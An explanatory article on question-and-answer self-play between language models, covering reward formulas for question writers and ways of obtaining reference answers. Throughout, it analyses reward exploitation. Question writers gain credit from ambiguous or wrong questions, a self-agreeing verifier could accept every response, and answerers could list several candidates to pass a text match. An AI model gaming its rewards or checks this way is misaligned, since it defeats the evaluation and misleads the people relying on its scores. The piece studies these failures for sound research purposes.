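# Question-and-answer games between language models as a source of adversarial test data

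## What a question-and-answer game between models is

In a question-and-answer game between language models, one model writes questions and another tries to answer them. Researchers use the results to build a test set, rank the models or train them further. The first model is the question writer, also called the proposer, challenger or author. The second is the answerer, also called the solver or responder. Self-play is the general name for setups in which models supply each other's tasks, whether they involve one model in both roles, two copies of a model or two different models.

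The main reason for interest in these games is that good test questions are running out. A benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, stops separating models once the best of them answer nearly all of it correctly. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) recounts how models saturated GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, within a year, although its makers had thought it beyond the methods of the time. New questions no longer stay difficult for long either. *MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a contest in which models set each other mathematics problems, points to strong results on AIME 2026, that year's edition of an American school competition.

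Harder questions are expensive to get from people. *The Token Games* (Henniger and Poesia, 2026), which describes another duel between models, reports that Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-written questions, needed a $500,000 prize pool. It also notes that the best models scored close to 90% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, about a year after its release. Having a model write questions costs only what it takes to run the model, and a stronger model can in principle write harder ones. But model-written questions may have wrong answers, omit a needed assumption or allow several readings. Henniger and Poesia say this is why researchers have mostly used them for training and not for evaluation.

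### One round, played twice

Suppose the question writer produces this: "A baker has 60 rolls. She sells half of them on Monday and a third of the remainder on Tuesday. How many are left?" It also submits a reference answer, 20, which is used to mark the answerer's response.

A verifier then checks that the question is valid, meaning that it gives enough information, contains no contradiction, and has one correct answer (or a stated rule for accepting several). The verifier can be a program, a person or another model. Anyone can check the question about the baker's rolls: 30 remain after Monday, a third of 30 is 10, and 20 are left.

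The answerer now receives the question without the reference answer. It usually makes several attempts, because a language model's output varies from run to run. Suppose seven of eight attempts end in 20 and one contains a mistake. The solve rate, the share of correct attempts, is then 7/8. A scoring rule turns the attempts into points. Under the simplest rule, the answerer gets a point for each success and the question writer gets a point for each failure, so the answerer scores seven and the question writer scores one. Real games rearrange these steps (in MathDuels, the validity check runs only when at least one answerer has failed), but they have much the same parts.

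Deleting three words, so that the baker sells "half of them on Monday and a third on Tuesday", makes it unclear what the third refers to. If she sells a third of the remainder, 20 rolls are left, which is still the reference answer. If she sells a third of the original 60, she sells 30 and then 20, and 10 are left. If the same answerer takes the second reading in half of its attempts and makes no slips, its solve rate drops to 4/8 and the question writer's credit rises from one point to four.

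Each attempt that ended in 10 computed a half and a third of 60 and subtracted both correctly, so the answerer's arithmetic has not got worse. The successes are poor evidence too, because they depended partly on choosing the reading the question writer had in mind. An attempt that pointed out the missing words, arguably the best response, would have scored zero. A wrong reference answer does even more damage. If the question writer had submitted 15 by mistake, every competent attempt would have failed, and the easiest question in the set would have looked like the hardest. A failure is therefore evidence of a missing skill only if the question was valid, the reference answer was right and correct answers were marked as correct.

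### Testing with the game and training with it

In evaluation, researchers usually don't change the models' weights, the numbers set in training that determine a model's behaviour. They prompt each model to write a hard question or solve one, then rank the models by the results. Some versions search for harmful answers instead of wrong ones. A model may adapt a little during a match if its prompt includes the earlier rounds, but nothing carries over after the match. A bad question therefore distorts only the scores.

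*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes the general loop when the game is instead used for training. The question writer and the answerer start as copies of one pretrained model. The question writer produces a question and the answerer attempts it. Each model then receives a reward, based on either a verifier or the agreement among the answerer's own attempts. Training updates both models, and the loop repeats.

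The updates come from reinforcement learning. The model produces an output, a rule assigns it a number called the reward, and training adjusts the weights so that highly rewarded outputs become more probable. Nobody has to show the model what a good output looks like. The usual algorithm in these games is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and compares each reward with the others in the group:

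advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes outputs that score above the mean more likely and those that score below it less likely. Earlier methods trained a second model, often as large as the first, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group average instead, so it doesn't need the second model. For the clear version of the baker's question, with a reward of 1 for a correct attempt and 0 otherwise, the seven correct attempts each get an advantage of about +0.38 and the incorrect one gets −2.65. If all attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero. *RePO* (2025) points out that this happens most on questions that are far too easy or far too hard, so the answerer learns little from them. *OR Else* (2026) adds that the advantage estimate also depends on the size of the group and on how varied its rewards are.

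The same formula trains the question writer. Suppose the reward is the share of failed attempts, and a group contains four questions. Three are clear, and one attempt in eight fails on each. The fourth is ambiguous because of its missing words, and four attempts in eight fail. The ambiguous question gets an advantage of +1.73 and each clear one gets −0.58. The update therefore makes questions like the ambiguous one more probable, because the reward depends on how many attempts failed and not on why. Earning a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose is called reward exploitation. The model doesn't have to intend it, because a few ambiguous questions turn up by chance and the update then reinforces them.

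This kind of pressure can change a model greatly over thousands of updates. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained a model with GRPO for 10,400 steps, sampling 16 outputs per question, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The mathematics questions in that run had known answers, and a program marked the model's responses. DeepSeek-AI avoided using neural reward models (models that learn to grade outputs) in the run because it had found that they were open to exploitation in large-scale training. A self-play loop that writes its own questions, and often its own reference answers, loses much of this protection against exploitation. Designers try to restore it with data gates, which are checks that a question must pass before it counts in scoring or training.

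### Three older versions of the idea

Both MathDuels and The Token Games refer to a contest in Venice in 1535 between Niccolò Tartaglia and Antonio Maria Fior. MacTutor's *Tartaglia versus Cardan*, a page of translated extracts mostly from Tartaglia, gives the terms as an acquaintance repeated them to Tartaglia. Each man would set thirty problems, "each of a different kind", seal them and leave them with a notary. Each would then have forty or fifty days to solve the other's problems. According to History News Network, the stakes were reputation and a tavern dinner for every unsolved problem.

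Fior had studied under Scipione dal Ferro, who had found and never published a rule for cubic equations of the form x³ + px = q. All thirty of Fior's problems were of that form, whatever the agreement said about different kinds, while Tartaglia's covered a range of algebra and geometry. Tartaglia found the rule on 12 February. By his own account, which MacTutor reports in a separate article, he then solved the whole set within two hours, and Fior solved none of his. (The dates are shaky. Friedrich Katscher puts the discovery eight days before the deadline, whereas History News Network has the two men only handing over their problems on 22 February.)

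Xu and colleagues take the duel as proof that opponents can expose a gap that no fixed test would find. That is a fair reading, but Fior's half of the duel also shows a weakness of tests written by an opponent. All thirty of his problems tested for the same trade secret. Tartaglia would have scored close to zero on 11 February and full marks two days later, and neither score would have been much of a guide to his general mathematical ability.

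The more direct precursor is a line of work in which people write questions intended to make a model fail. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave paid writers a passage and a target label, which said whether the passage supports a statement, contradicts it, or does neither. The writer had to write a statement that fitted the label but that the model would label differently, with up to five tries in the first round and ten in later rounds. Two other people then checked each apparent success, and a third broke ties. Over the three rounds, the model's label differed from the writer's on 18.54% of items, but the checkers confirmed model errors on only 9.52%, leaving almost half of the apparent failures unconfirmed.

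Checkers confirmed about 62% of the apparent failures in the first round, but only about 49% in the second, which used a stronger model. Confirmed errors fell by more than half, from 18.33% of items to 8.07%, while unconfirmed ones fell by only a quarter. If that pattern holds more widely, the better the answerer, the larger the share of its apparent failures that are faults in the questions. Three rounds of one dataset can't establish this, but it would be expected if question writers keep making mistakes at a roughly steady rate. The average human time per verified example also rose, from 199 seconds to 355.

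Dynabench turned the procedure into a public platform with four tasks, where other people also verify the examples that fool a model. Even a valid question can be marked wrongly, however. For the reading-comprehension task, a program tallies the words that the model's answer shares with the question writer's, and counts the model as fooled if the overlap is low enough. *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, a small 2022 study with three trained annotators, found that the platform sometimes credited them with fooling the model when they judged that they hadn't, and sometimes missed cases where they had. There is also disagreement about whether questions that people collect this way test a model fairly.

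The third ancestor took people out altogether. Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, let two policies, Alice and Bob, take turns controlling one agent, for instance in a maze with a door and a light switch. Alice acts for a while and stops. Bob must then either undo what Alice did or, after a reset, reproduce it. Apart from a scaling factor, the rewards are:

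Bob's reward = −(Bob's time)

Alice's reward = Bob's time − Alice's time, or zero if that is negative

If Bob fails, his time counts as the number of steps left in the episode after Alice's turn. With a limit of 30 steps, a 5-step task that Bob fails gives Alice a reward of 25 − 5 = 20, while a 10-step task that he fails gives her only 20 − 10 = 10. Alice therefore does best by setting the simplest tasks that Bob cannot yet do, and the tasks get harder as he improves.

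Alice sets a task by performing it, so in the reset version Bob always faces something that the agent has just shown to be possible from the same starting point. Sukhbaatar and colleagues use this to show that, in small deterministic worlds where a lookup table can hold each policy, Bob ends up taking the shortest route between any two states. Once training has settled, Alice can't still be earning a positive reward, because that would mean Bob was slower than a route Alice had just demonstrated and could still improve. They offer no such guarantee for neural networks. The argument fails for the ambiguous baker's question even in the simple case, because the question writer can keep earning credit when the answerer has no arithmetic left to learn.

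### Why chess is an imperfect comparison

People often explain self-play between language models by comparing it to board games. Yu and colleagues name AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself, as the inspiration for the trained versions. The comparison holds to the extent that the two players improve together and each always faces an opponent of about the right strength.

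In chess, neither player can change the rules and the final position settles the result, so a program that wins more often plays better chess. In a question-and-answer game, one player writes the task and may also supply the answer used to judge the other player. The question writer can raise its score by writing either harder questions or worse ones, and a reward that depends only on failures does not distinguish between them.

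The rules of chess settle who won, and some question-and-answer games have a partial equivalent. Henniger and Poesia restrict their duels to puzzles written as short programs, so a computer can check whether a proposed solution works. This excludes questions that can't be expressed as code. Without such an outside check, a mistake that both models share can go unnoticed, because the reference answer and the attempts agree and the round counts as a success. Yu and colleagues call self-play on language tasks "surprisingly brittle" and report that it often stalls or goes backwards after early gains. They attribute this partly to models reinforcing their own biases and partly to the questions becoming less varied.

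## How the question writer is rewarded

In the baker example, three missing words raised the question writer's credit from one point to four. That simple rule gives the question writer 1 − p for each question, where p is the solve rate. Most other formulas are attempts to fix it.

The reward reaches its maximum of 1 when no attempt can succeed, because p is then 0. *ASK-E* (Pratt, Park and colleagues, 2026), which describes a test of question writing, gives the example of guessing a number between one and a million. A model needs no mathematics to write this question, yet it earns more than a hard problem that the answerer solves one time in ten.

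### Four formulas compared

The most direct repair is to stop paying for questions that nobody solves. *Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a system in which a single model writes programming tasks and then attempts them. Its reward for the question writer is:

reward = 0 if p = 0 or p = 1, and 1 − p otherwise

The simple rule already gave no reward for a question that every attempt solves, so the only change is for questions that no attempt solves (p = 0), from which the answerer would learn little anyway.

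Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, pay most for questions of middling difficulty. Their system trains two copies of one model, a question writer and an answerer, on mathematics. The main part of the question writer's reward is:

reward = 1 − 2 × |p − ½|

The reward rises linearly from 0 at p = 0 to 1 at p = ½, then falls back to 0 at p = 1. R-Zero has no reference answers, so it samples ten answers, treats the most common one as correct, and uses the share that agree with it in place of p. This share, called the answer consistency, can be high even when the answerer is wrong.

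*SAGE* also requires the question writer to predict the solution to its own problem, and gives it a positive reward only if its answer is right and the opponent's is wrong. If that reward is 1 and the reward for every other outcome is 0, the average reward is 0 when the question writer is wrong and 1 − p when it is right, where p is the probability that the opponent answers correctly.

The table gives all four rewards for the same values of p, assuming that p is the true solve rate.

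| Solve rate p | Payment for failure | Absolute Zero | R-Zero's curve | SAGE, if the question writer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For solvable questions, Absolute Zero and R-Zero differ most when the solver's success rate, p, is 0.1. Absolute Zero then gives a reward of 0.9, and R-Zero gives 0.2. The argument for favoring questions with p near 0.5 is that GRPO learns from differences within a group of attempts, and the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), is largest at 0.5.

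In practice the two rules are closer than they look in the table, because a real system has to estimate p from a few attempts. If a question's true solve rate is 0.1, the answerer will fail all eight of eight attempts about 43% of the time, and Absolute Zero's rule then gives no reward. The expected reward for n attempts is (1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 8, this is 0.47 at p = 0.1 and peaks at 0.65 when p is about 0.26, so the question writer does best with questions that the answerer solves about a quarter of the time. With 64 attempts, the solve rate that maximizes the expected reward would fall to about 0.06.

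### Why the zero needs a correct answer

In Absolute Zero, the reference answers come from running code, so a zero solve rate on a valid task means the task was too hard for the answerer. Each task consists of a program, an input and an output. The question writer supplies the program and input, and Python computes the output. The answerer must predict the output, find an input that produces it, or write a program from examples. Before a task counts, the program must run without error, avoid certain sensitive packages and give the same output twice. A proposal that fails these checks earns −1. If every attempt at a valid prediction task fails, the question writer earns nothing for it.

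Suppose a question leaves out information needed to answer it, and the question writer submits a guess as the reference answer. If one attempt in eight matches that guess, p is 1/8 and Absolute Zero's formula gives the question writer a reward of 7/8, close to the maximum.

With a majority-vote label, the zero reward for p = 0 never applies, because at least one attempt always matches the most common answer. If eight attempts give eight different answers, the consistency is 1/8 and the formula gives 7/8, the highest reward the question writer can get. R-Zero's curve handles this case better, giving only 0.2 for ten different answers to one question, but it still gives the full 1 when answers split evenly between two readings of an ambiguous question. Having the question writer submit its own answer doesn't help. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which extends the R-Zero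 framework to images, notes that the reward uses the answerer's voted label instead.

Questions checked by running code can still have faults. When the answerer has to write a program from examples, infinitely many programs fit the examples given. Absolute Zero's question writer therefore adds a message describing the intended program, but the system doesn't constrain the message's content. A vague message could lower the solve rate without bringing it to zero, even though every reference output is correct.

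SAGE deals with impossible questions differently, since a question writer that can't answer its own question earns nothing except by luck. It also keeps something that Absolute Zero throws away. If the question writer can solve a problem and the answerer never can, SAGE pays in full, whereas Absolute Zero pays zero. Fior's cubic equations would have earned him the maximum until Tartaglia found the rule. (A question writer can also be right because it holds information that the answerer has no way to obtain, which is a separate weakness.)

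How well this works depends on what decides whether the question writer is right. SAGE's programming game settles this by running the code, while its mathematics game uses another language model as judge. Across models of one to four billion parameters, *SAGE* reports gains of up to 10% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and up to 8% on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. When the opponent was removed but rewards were still checked by running code, the improvement shrank by 40–70%. This is decent evidence that an opponent helps, but not that SAGE's reward rule is better than Absolute Zero's, which also depends on an answerer's failures.

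### Paying for the gap between two answerers

With a single answerer, "too hard" and "impossible" look the same. A second answerer can help to separate them. The idea comes from environment design, a branch of reinforcement learning in which one agent builds the tasks that another trains on. Regret is the difference between the best achievable score on a task and the score a player actually got. Nobody knows the best achievable score on a newly invented task, so PAIRED, a method that Dennis, Jaques and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses a second player's score as a stand-in. Translated to questions, the reward is:

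reward = stronger player's solve rate − weaker player's solve rate

An impossible question earns 0 − 0 = 0, and a trivial one earns 1 − 1 = 0. If both players split evenly between the two readings of the baker's question, it earns 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The question with the wrong reference answer of 15 also earns nothing, since both players fail against it. The highest reward goes to a question that the stronger player always solves and the weaker player never does. A faulty question can still earn a reward. If the stronger player chooses the intended reading three times in four and the weaker player only half the time, the ambiguous question earns 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25, although neither player has made an arithmetic mistake.

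The drawback of this protection is that the reward can't detect weaknesses the players share. Suppose both always misread "a third of the remainder" as a third of the original amount. Both then fail the clear version of the baker's question, the gap is zero, and the question writer earns the same reward for a good question as for an impossible one. Training on this reward therefore gives the question writer no incentive to look for mistakes that both models make, which matters most when the two come from the same family or learned from similar data. The problem is worse if the reference answer comes from a third model with the same weakness, because a player that had overcome it would be marked wrong for a correct answer, and the gap could turn negative.

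*ASK-E* uses a similar idea to benchmark question writing. Pratt and colleagues point out that a question writer can know a problem is too hard for some model without being able to solve it, as with the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. They therefore ask for a question that exactly one of two models can answer, which they call calibrated. The question writer first puts four trial questions to the pair and sees a summary of each response. It then writes a final question, which a separate model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, answers three times. If the three answers agree, that answer becomes the reference.

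Pratt and colleagues ran each of five question writers ten times on every one of the 190 possible pairs of 20 answerers. The best writer, Gemini 3.1 Pro, produced a calibrated question in 44.9% of sessions, and the weakest, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, in 25.2%. Without the trial questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell to 16.3%, mostly because both answerers succeeded. Most of its score therefore came from adapting to the pair rather than from writing generally difficult questions.

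This scoring rewards chance differences between the models' results more than regret does. If two models have solve rates a and b, the probability that exactly one succeeds on a single attempt is a(1 − b) + b(1 − a). When both rates are one half, this probability is 0.5, which is higher than the best question writer's score, even though the regret is zero. Pratt and colleagues acknowledge that a question could ask the models to flip a coin. Requiring three matching answers should catch most questions of that kind, and this requirement rejected at most 1% of any question writer's sessions. But an ambiguous question would pass if Gemini 3.1 Pro always chose the same reading and the two answerers differed.

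The paper's check on which model succeeded is more reassuring. In only 75 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 853 calibrated sessions (8.8%), the model that answered correctly was the weaker of the pair. Chance alone would give around 30% with five calibrated sessions per pair, rather than 50%, because the same ten questions decide which model counts as weaker. Most of the calibrated questions therefore do seem to reflect a consistent difference between the models. Regrading every session with Claude Opus 5, from a different developer, changed no question writer's rate by more than 0.6 percentage points.

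The researchers also trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to write questions for answerers no stronger than itself. It earned +1 when exactly one answerer succeeded, +0.2 when both did and −0.2 when neither did, plus a bonus for variety on calibrated questions only. Pratt and colleagues found that it helped to reward easy questions more than overly hard ones, and suggest that unclear questions may tend to be among the overly hard ones. The safeguard against unstable answers was weaker here because the reference answer was a single response from the model being trained.

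Calibration improved in all three training runs. Average accuracy on 550 mathematics problems also rose by 1.1 percentage points, although the model was never rewarded for answering correctly. The gain appeared in every run but was small. The biggest improvement on any one benchmark, three points on AIME 2025, is about one problem out of 30.

*Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) keeps R-Zero's curve and gives the question writer extra credit when several versions of the answerer disagree. Like regret, this bonus depends on differences between answerers, but the versions can also disagree because they interpret an ambiguous question differently.

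### Paying for a hint that changes the answer

None of these formulas suits a request for travel advice or a short story, which has no single correct answer and so no solve rate. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, replace p with a measure of how far a hint changes the answerer's response. (Chengsong Huang is the first author of both R-Zero and G-Zero.) The question writer produces a request and a hint. The answerer responds without seeing the hint, and the system then calculates how probable that same response would have been with the hint in view:

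δ = average over tokens of [log probability without the hint − log probability with it]

A δ of 0.05 means that the hint makes each token (a word or part of a word) of the original response about 5% less probable on average. δ should be close to zero if the answerer already had the information in the hint or if the hint contains nothing useful. Averaging over tokens keeps the question writer from raising δ just by asking for long responses.

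It could still write long hints to push the response around, so the reward includes two penalties:

reward = δ − length penalty − repetition penalty

The length penalty is 0.03 for every 100 characters beyond the first 200, so a 400-character hint receives a penalty of 0.06. For the repetition penalty, similar questions are grouped by their overlapping word sequences, and each question's penalty equals its group's share of the batch. A question in a group that makes up a quarter of the batch therefore loses 0.25. Both penalties are large compared with δ, which averaged between 0.04 and 0.06 across the types of request that the system kept for training in the first round.

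δ measures change, and change need not be improvement. A hint to answer in rhyme would make the original response much less probable without revealing any gap in the answerer's knowledge, and so might a false hint. The paper's mathematical guarantee assumes that the response written with the hint is usually the better one, which is the very thing in doubt. The next stage of training also works against the reward. It teaches the answerer to prefer the hinted response to the original, but only for pairs in the lower half of the δ range. Huang and colleagues give several reasons for this, including that high-δ hints are more likely to give the answer away. The question writer thus earns most for the kind of pair that the system later discards.

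After two rounds of G-Zero, the average over seven measures rose from 33.95% to 35.43% for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 42.77% to 43.90% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. R-Zero lowered the average for both models, to 32.59% and 40.89%, but scored higher than G-Zero on both mathematics benchmarks with the Qwen model. Four of the seven measures are different ways of scoring IFEval, a test of instruction following, so the average depends heavily on that skill. The results suggest that a hint-based reward can work without a reference answer, but the gains are too small to settle whether δ finds real weaknesses.

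### Does the shape of the reward matter?

In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) replaced the question writer's reward in Absolute Zero's code with 1 − 2 × |p − ½|, which peaks at p = ½. Final validation accuracy fell by 2%. R-Zero had used the same curve in a system that raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average on mathematics benchmarks by 6.49 points. Chae and colleagues conclude that R-Zero's gains must come from its other components.

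The result is a good reason not to assume that one half is always the best target. But it is weaker evidence about R-Zero than they suggest, because the curve serves a different purpose there. Absolute Zero applies it to a solve rate based on executed code, while R-Zero applies it to answer consistency, where the low reward for scattered answers also discourages some bad questions. R-Zero then trains the answerer only on questions where between three and seven of the ten answers agree with the majority. A question writer that aims for one half produces more questions that pass this filter. Absolute Zero has no such filter and uses valid tasks of any difficulty.

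The change was also mild. For any p of one half or more, the new reward is exactly twice the old one. The rules conflict only below one half, where the old reward rises as questions get harder and the new one falls. Even there, estimating p from a few attempts already moves the old rule's target away from the hardest questions. A 2% difference in one framework, with models of three and seven billion parameters, is weak evidence for a general rule about difficulty.

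R-Zero's success doesn't show that its curve is the right one either. In their main ablation, Huang and colleagues removed the repetition penalty and the filter one at a time but left the curve unchanged. Without the repetition penalty, the mathematics average fell from 49.07 to 45.76, close to the 45.01 they got with an untrained question writer. Variety may therefore matter at least as much as difficulty in that system. Swapping Absolute Zero's formula into R-Zero would be a fairer test of the curve.

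The benefit of training the question writer is also in some doubt. When *Absolute Zero* left the question writer untrained, the overall average dropped by only 1.4 points, from 46.8 to 45.4. In R-Zero, training the question writer added at least four points with the four-billion-parameter Qwen model, but only 1.6 with the eight-billion-parameter one.

In all these comparisons, rewards are judged by what the answerer learned. That is an indirect measure of how useful they are for building a test set, because an answerer can improve by training on a mixture of good and bad questions, while every bad question left in a test distorts the scores.

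## Where the reference answer comes from

Every reward formula above depends on which attempts count as correct, so an error in the reference answer becomes an error in the reward. Games get their reference answers by running code, starting from a document, taking a vote among the answerer's own attempts, or using a model as a judge. Each method gives some assurance, but none establishes that the reference is the one correct answer to the question.

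### Running code

Absolute Zero takes its reference answers from running code, and accepts a task only if two runs give the same output. Two matching runs suggest that the program always returns that output for that input, but they don't prove it. A program that returns one value 90% of the time and another value the other 10% would pass 82% of the time. But when a program does behave consistently, its output is a very safe reference answer, because it doesn't depend on any model being right.

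If the answerer has to predict a program's output, the program is itself the question, so the two always match. When the question is written in words, the program may compute the answer to a different question. Suppose the question writer poses the baker's problem with "a third of the remainder" but writes a program that computes 60 − 60/2 − 60/3. The program subtracts a third of the original 60, so Python returns 10 every time, but the correct answer is 20.

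The same gap can occur in puzzles where the answerer must find an input that satisfies a program, like those in Henniger and Poesia's duels. If the program tests whether x × x = 49, both 7 and −7 pass, and both are correct if the answerer sees only the program. But if the game also describes the task as finding the side of a square with an area of 49, −7 still passes but doesn't answer the question. Running the program can't reveal the mismatch, because the description isn't part of the code.

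Execution is also less of a safeguard when a model writes the expected results. In *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025), the question writer produces a programming problem and five unit tests, each pairing an input with its expected output. The computer runs the answerer's program on these inputs, but no reference solution confirms the expected outputs. If one of them is wrong, a correct program passes only four tests. The question writer gets its full reward whenever a program passes some tests but not all, so a trivial problem with one wrong test earns the same reward as a good hard problem. Training still raised Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct's score from 32.0% to 39.1% on 123 Codeforces contest problems, which suggests that enough of the tests were right to be useful.

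### A document the answerer doesn't have

Many questions can't be expressed as code. For these, the question writer can instead take the answer from a document that the answerer doesn't see. In *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), one model writes questions from a large collection of texts and then answers them without the source text.

In *Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025), the question writer receives one of 50,000 preset answers from public training sets and uses a search tool to work backwards to a question. Given "Castle Drogo", for instance, it searched for the castle's architect, Edwin Lutyens, and then for a garden he had created with Gertrude Jekyll. Its question asked which 20th-century castle in Devon was designed by the architect who worked with Jekyll on the garden at Hestercombe House. The answerer gets the question and the search tool, but not the preset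 answer or the pages the question writer found.

Because the question writer is rewarded for failures, it can benefit from asking questions that don't lead to the preset answer. Lu and colleagues therefore check whether each question is answerable. Simple rules first remove questions that are empty or very short, that contain the answer, or that the question writer produced without searching. The system then combines everything the question writer retrieved with four unrelated documents from other questions, and has a model answer from these documents without searching. If its answer matches the preset one, the question enters the game. The default model for this check is Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which is much larger than the models Lu and colleagues trained in most of their runs.

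A pass shows only that a model got from those documents to that answer once. The question may still have other correct answers, as in an example from Lu and colleagues. Starting from "Otis Williams", the question writer found pages about Williams, about an actor who had played him, and about the musician Johnny Otis. Its whole question was "Temptations singer". Williams was the only member of the Temptations with a page in the bundle, so a model restricted to the bundle could easily name him. But the group has had many singers, including David Ruffin and Eddie Kendricks. The answerer named Ruffin in one attempt and was marked wrong, then named Williams in another and was marked right. Both answers are correct, but the question writer still gets credit for the attempt that was marked wrong.

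The unrelated documents are meant to stop a similar trick. A question writer that has retrieved five biographies can write a question about who was born earliest, which is easy to answer from those five pages but impractical for someone searching the whole collection. A few extra biographies could reveal the problem, because one of them may describe somebody born earlier. They would rarely reveal that "Temptations singer" is ambiguous, since that would take a page about another member of the group. Searching specifically for rival answers would test uniqueness better than adding documents at random.

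Lu and colleagues measured how the check affected training with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table gives the trained model's average accuracy on general questions and on multi-hop questions, which require linking several facts.

| Check during training | General questions | Multi-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5 | 36.7 |
| Retrieved documents only | 58.5 | 38.2 |
| With 1 unrelated document | 58.5 | 36.9 |
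| With 4 unrelated documents | 60.0 | 41.6 |
| With 7 unrelated documents | 57.8 | 35.9 |

On general questions, most of the benefit came from having any check. The evidence for adding unrelated documents is weaker, because the multi-hop score fell with one document, rose with four and fell again with seven. The figures also measure how well the answerer learned, not how many accepted questions had a single correct answer.

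The collection can also introduce errors. Lu and colleagues use a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so the reference answer to a question about who currently holds a post or record could be out of date. This does little harm when the answerer searches the same copy, but a model with more recent knowledge could be marked wrong for a correct answer.

### A majority vote

For arithmetic and algebra, Chen and colleagues take the reference answer from a majority vote, without using code or documents. The answerer attempts each question four times, and the most common answer becomes the label. Attempts that match it score 1 and the rest score 0. The researchers considered having the question writer supply the answer, but the same model plays both roles, so they had no reason to trust one over the other. They supply only a prompt that names the topic and the kind of question.

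A vote usually removes occasional mistakes. In the baker example, seven attempts that end in 20 outvote one mistake. But a vote can't remove a mistake that most attempts share. One question that Chen and colleagues print is 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111. The division gives about 3.69, so the total is about 235.69, but in the printed solution the answerer rounds 3.69 down to 3 and gets 235.

If all eight attempts rounded down in this way, the label would be 235, the answer consistency would be 8/8, and every attempt would earn the full reward. The vote alone would make this look like an easy question that the answerer had mastered. GRPO would compute an advantage of zero for every attempt, so training on this question would not discourage the mistake.

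The problem gets worse if one attempt in a later group of eight keeps the fraction. The seven wrong attempts would each get an advantage of +0.38, and the correct one would get −2.65. The same advantages made a slip less likely in the baker's question, but here they would make the correct method less likely.

More attempts don't solve this. If the answerer gives the correct answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer the other 60%, the correct answer wins a vote of eight outright about 17% of the time, and a vote of 64 only about 4% of the time. If the wrong attempts were scattered over many numbers, the correct answer would usually win with the same 40%. Voting should therefore work well for slips in long multiplication, which can produce almost any number, and badly for misconceptions, which produce the same wrong number every time. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the risk of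 reinforcing consistent mistakes and suggest adding some questions with known answers.

Their results partly fit this. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on questions it wrote itself and compared it with a baseline rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. A model can score higher just by putting its answer where the marking program can find it, so the baseline shows how much of the improvement comes from formatting rather than better mathematics.

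| Training | Three-digit multiplication | Linear equations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 44.0% |
| Reward for format only | 82.6% | 55.3% |
| Reward for matching the vote | 94.8% | 60.0% |

Format accounts for only 3.5 of the 15.7 points gained on multiplication, so the model probably did get better at multiplying. The evidence that voting improved its algebra is weak. On linear equations, format accounts for 11.3 of the 16 points gained. The remaining 4.7 points are about five questions on a 100-question test, and they depend on how often the question writer was updated. Updating it every five steps gave the 60.0% in the table. Updating it at every step gave 55.6%, every ten steps 54.6%, and never 56.3%, all close to the format-only score. Chen and colleagues also report each run's best test accuracy over 100 steps, which inflates the results of runs whose scores fluctuate.

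### A model that compares answers

Voting requires answers that a program can match exactly. Answers about long documents are often phrases or sentences, so two correct ones may share few words. *SPELL* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by giving one model three roles. As question writer, the model reads up to five newly sampled documents from a larger set and writes a question and a reference answer. As answerer, it sees the whole set and makes eight attempts. As verifier, it judges eight times whether each attempt means the same as the reference answer, and the majority verdict counts.

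The verifier compares the response with the reference answer but doesn't check whether the reference answer is right. Yang and colleagues argue that a wrong reference answer usually leads to a solve rate near zero or one, where their reward is low. That is true if the answerer's responses never or always match the wrong reference answer. If they match it half the time, the question writer receives the maximum reward.

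Withholding some of the documents from the question writer, so that they act as distractors and make the question harder, can also create wrong reference answers. If the question asks which company made the largest loss, the correct answer in the first five reports may be wrong for the full set. The question about the earliest-born person has the same weakness. Yang and colleagues filter out questions that the answerer can get right without any documents, but this only checks whether the documents are needed, not whether the answer is unique.

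An attempt counts as correct if the reference answer appears anywhere in the response or if a majority of the verifier's judgments accept it. The verifier allows correct answers to count even when they are worded differently from the reference. Without it, the trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average score fell from 47.2 to 44.0, and its score on questions about financial reports fell from 45.8 to 39.4.

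The weakness of this rule is that the verifier can't reject a response that passes the text match. If the reference answer is 1911, the response "1910, 1911 or 1912" contains it and passes, even if all eight verdicts are negative. Training could therefore teach an answerer to list several candidates instead of choosing one. The final tests might not expose this habit, because on free-text questions Yang and colleagues again accept a response if either the text match or a judge approves it. The judge in these tests is a stronger outside model.

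The verifier's training has a similar problem. The verifier receives a reward whenever a verdict agrees with the majority of its own eight verdicts, whether or not the verdict is correct. A verifier that accepted every response would therefore receive the maximum reward, as would one that rejected every response.

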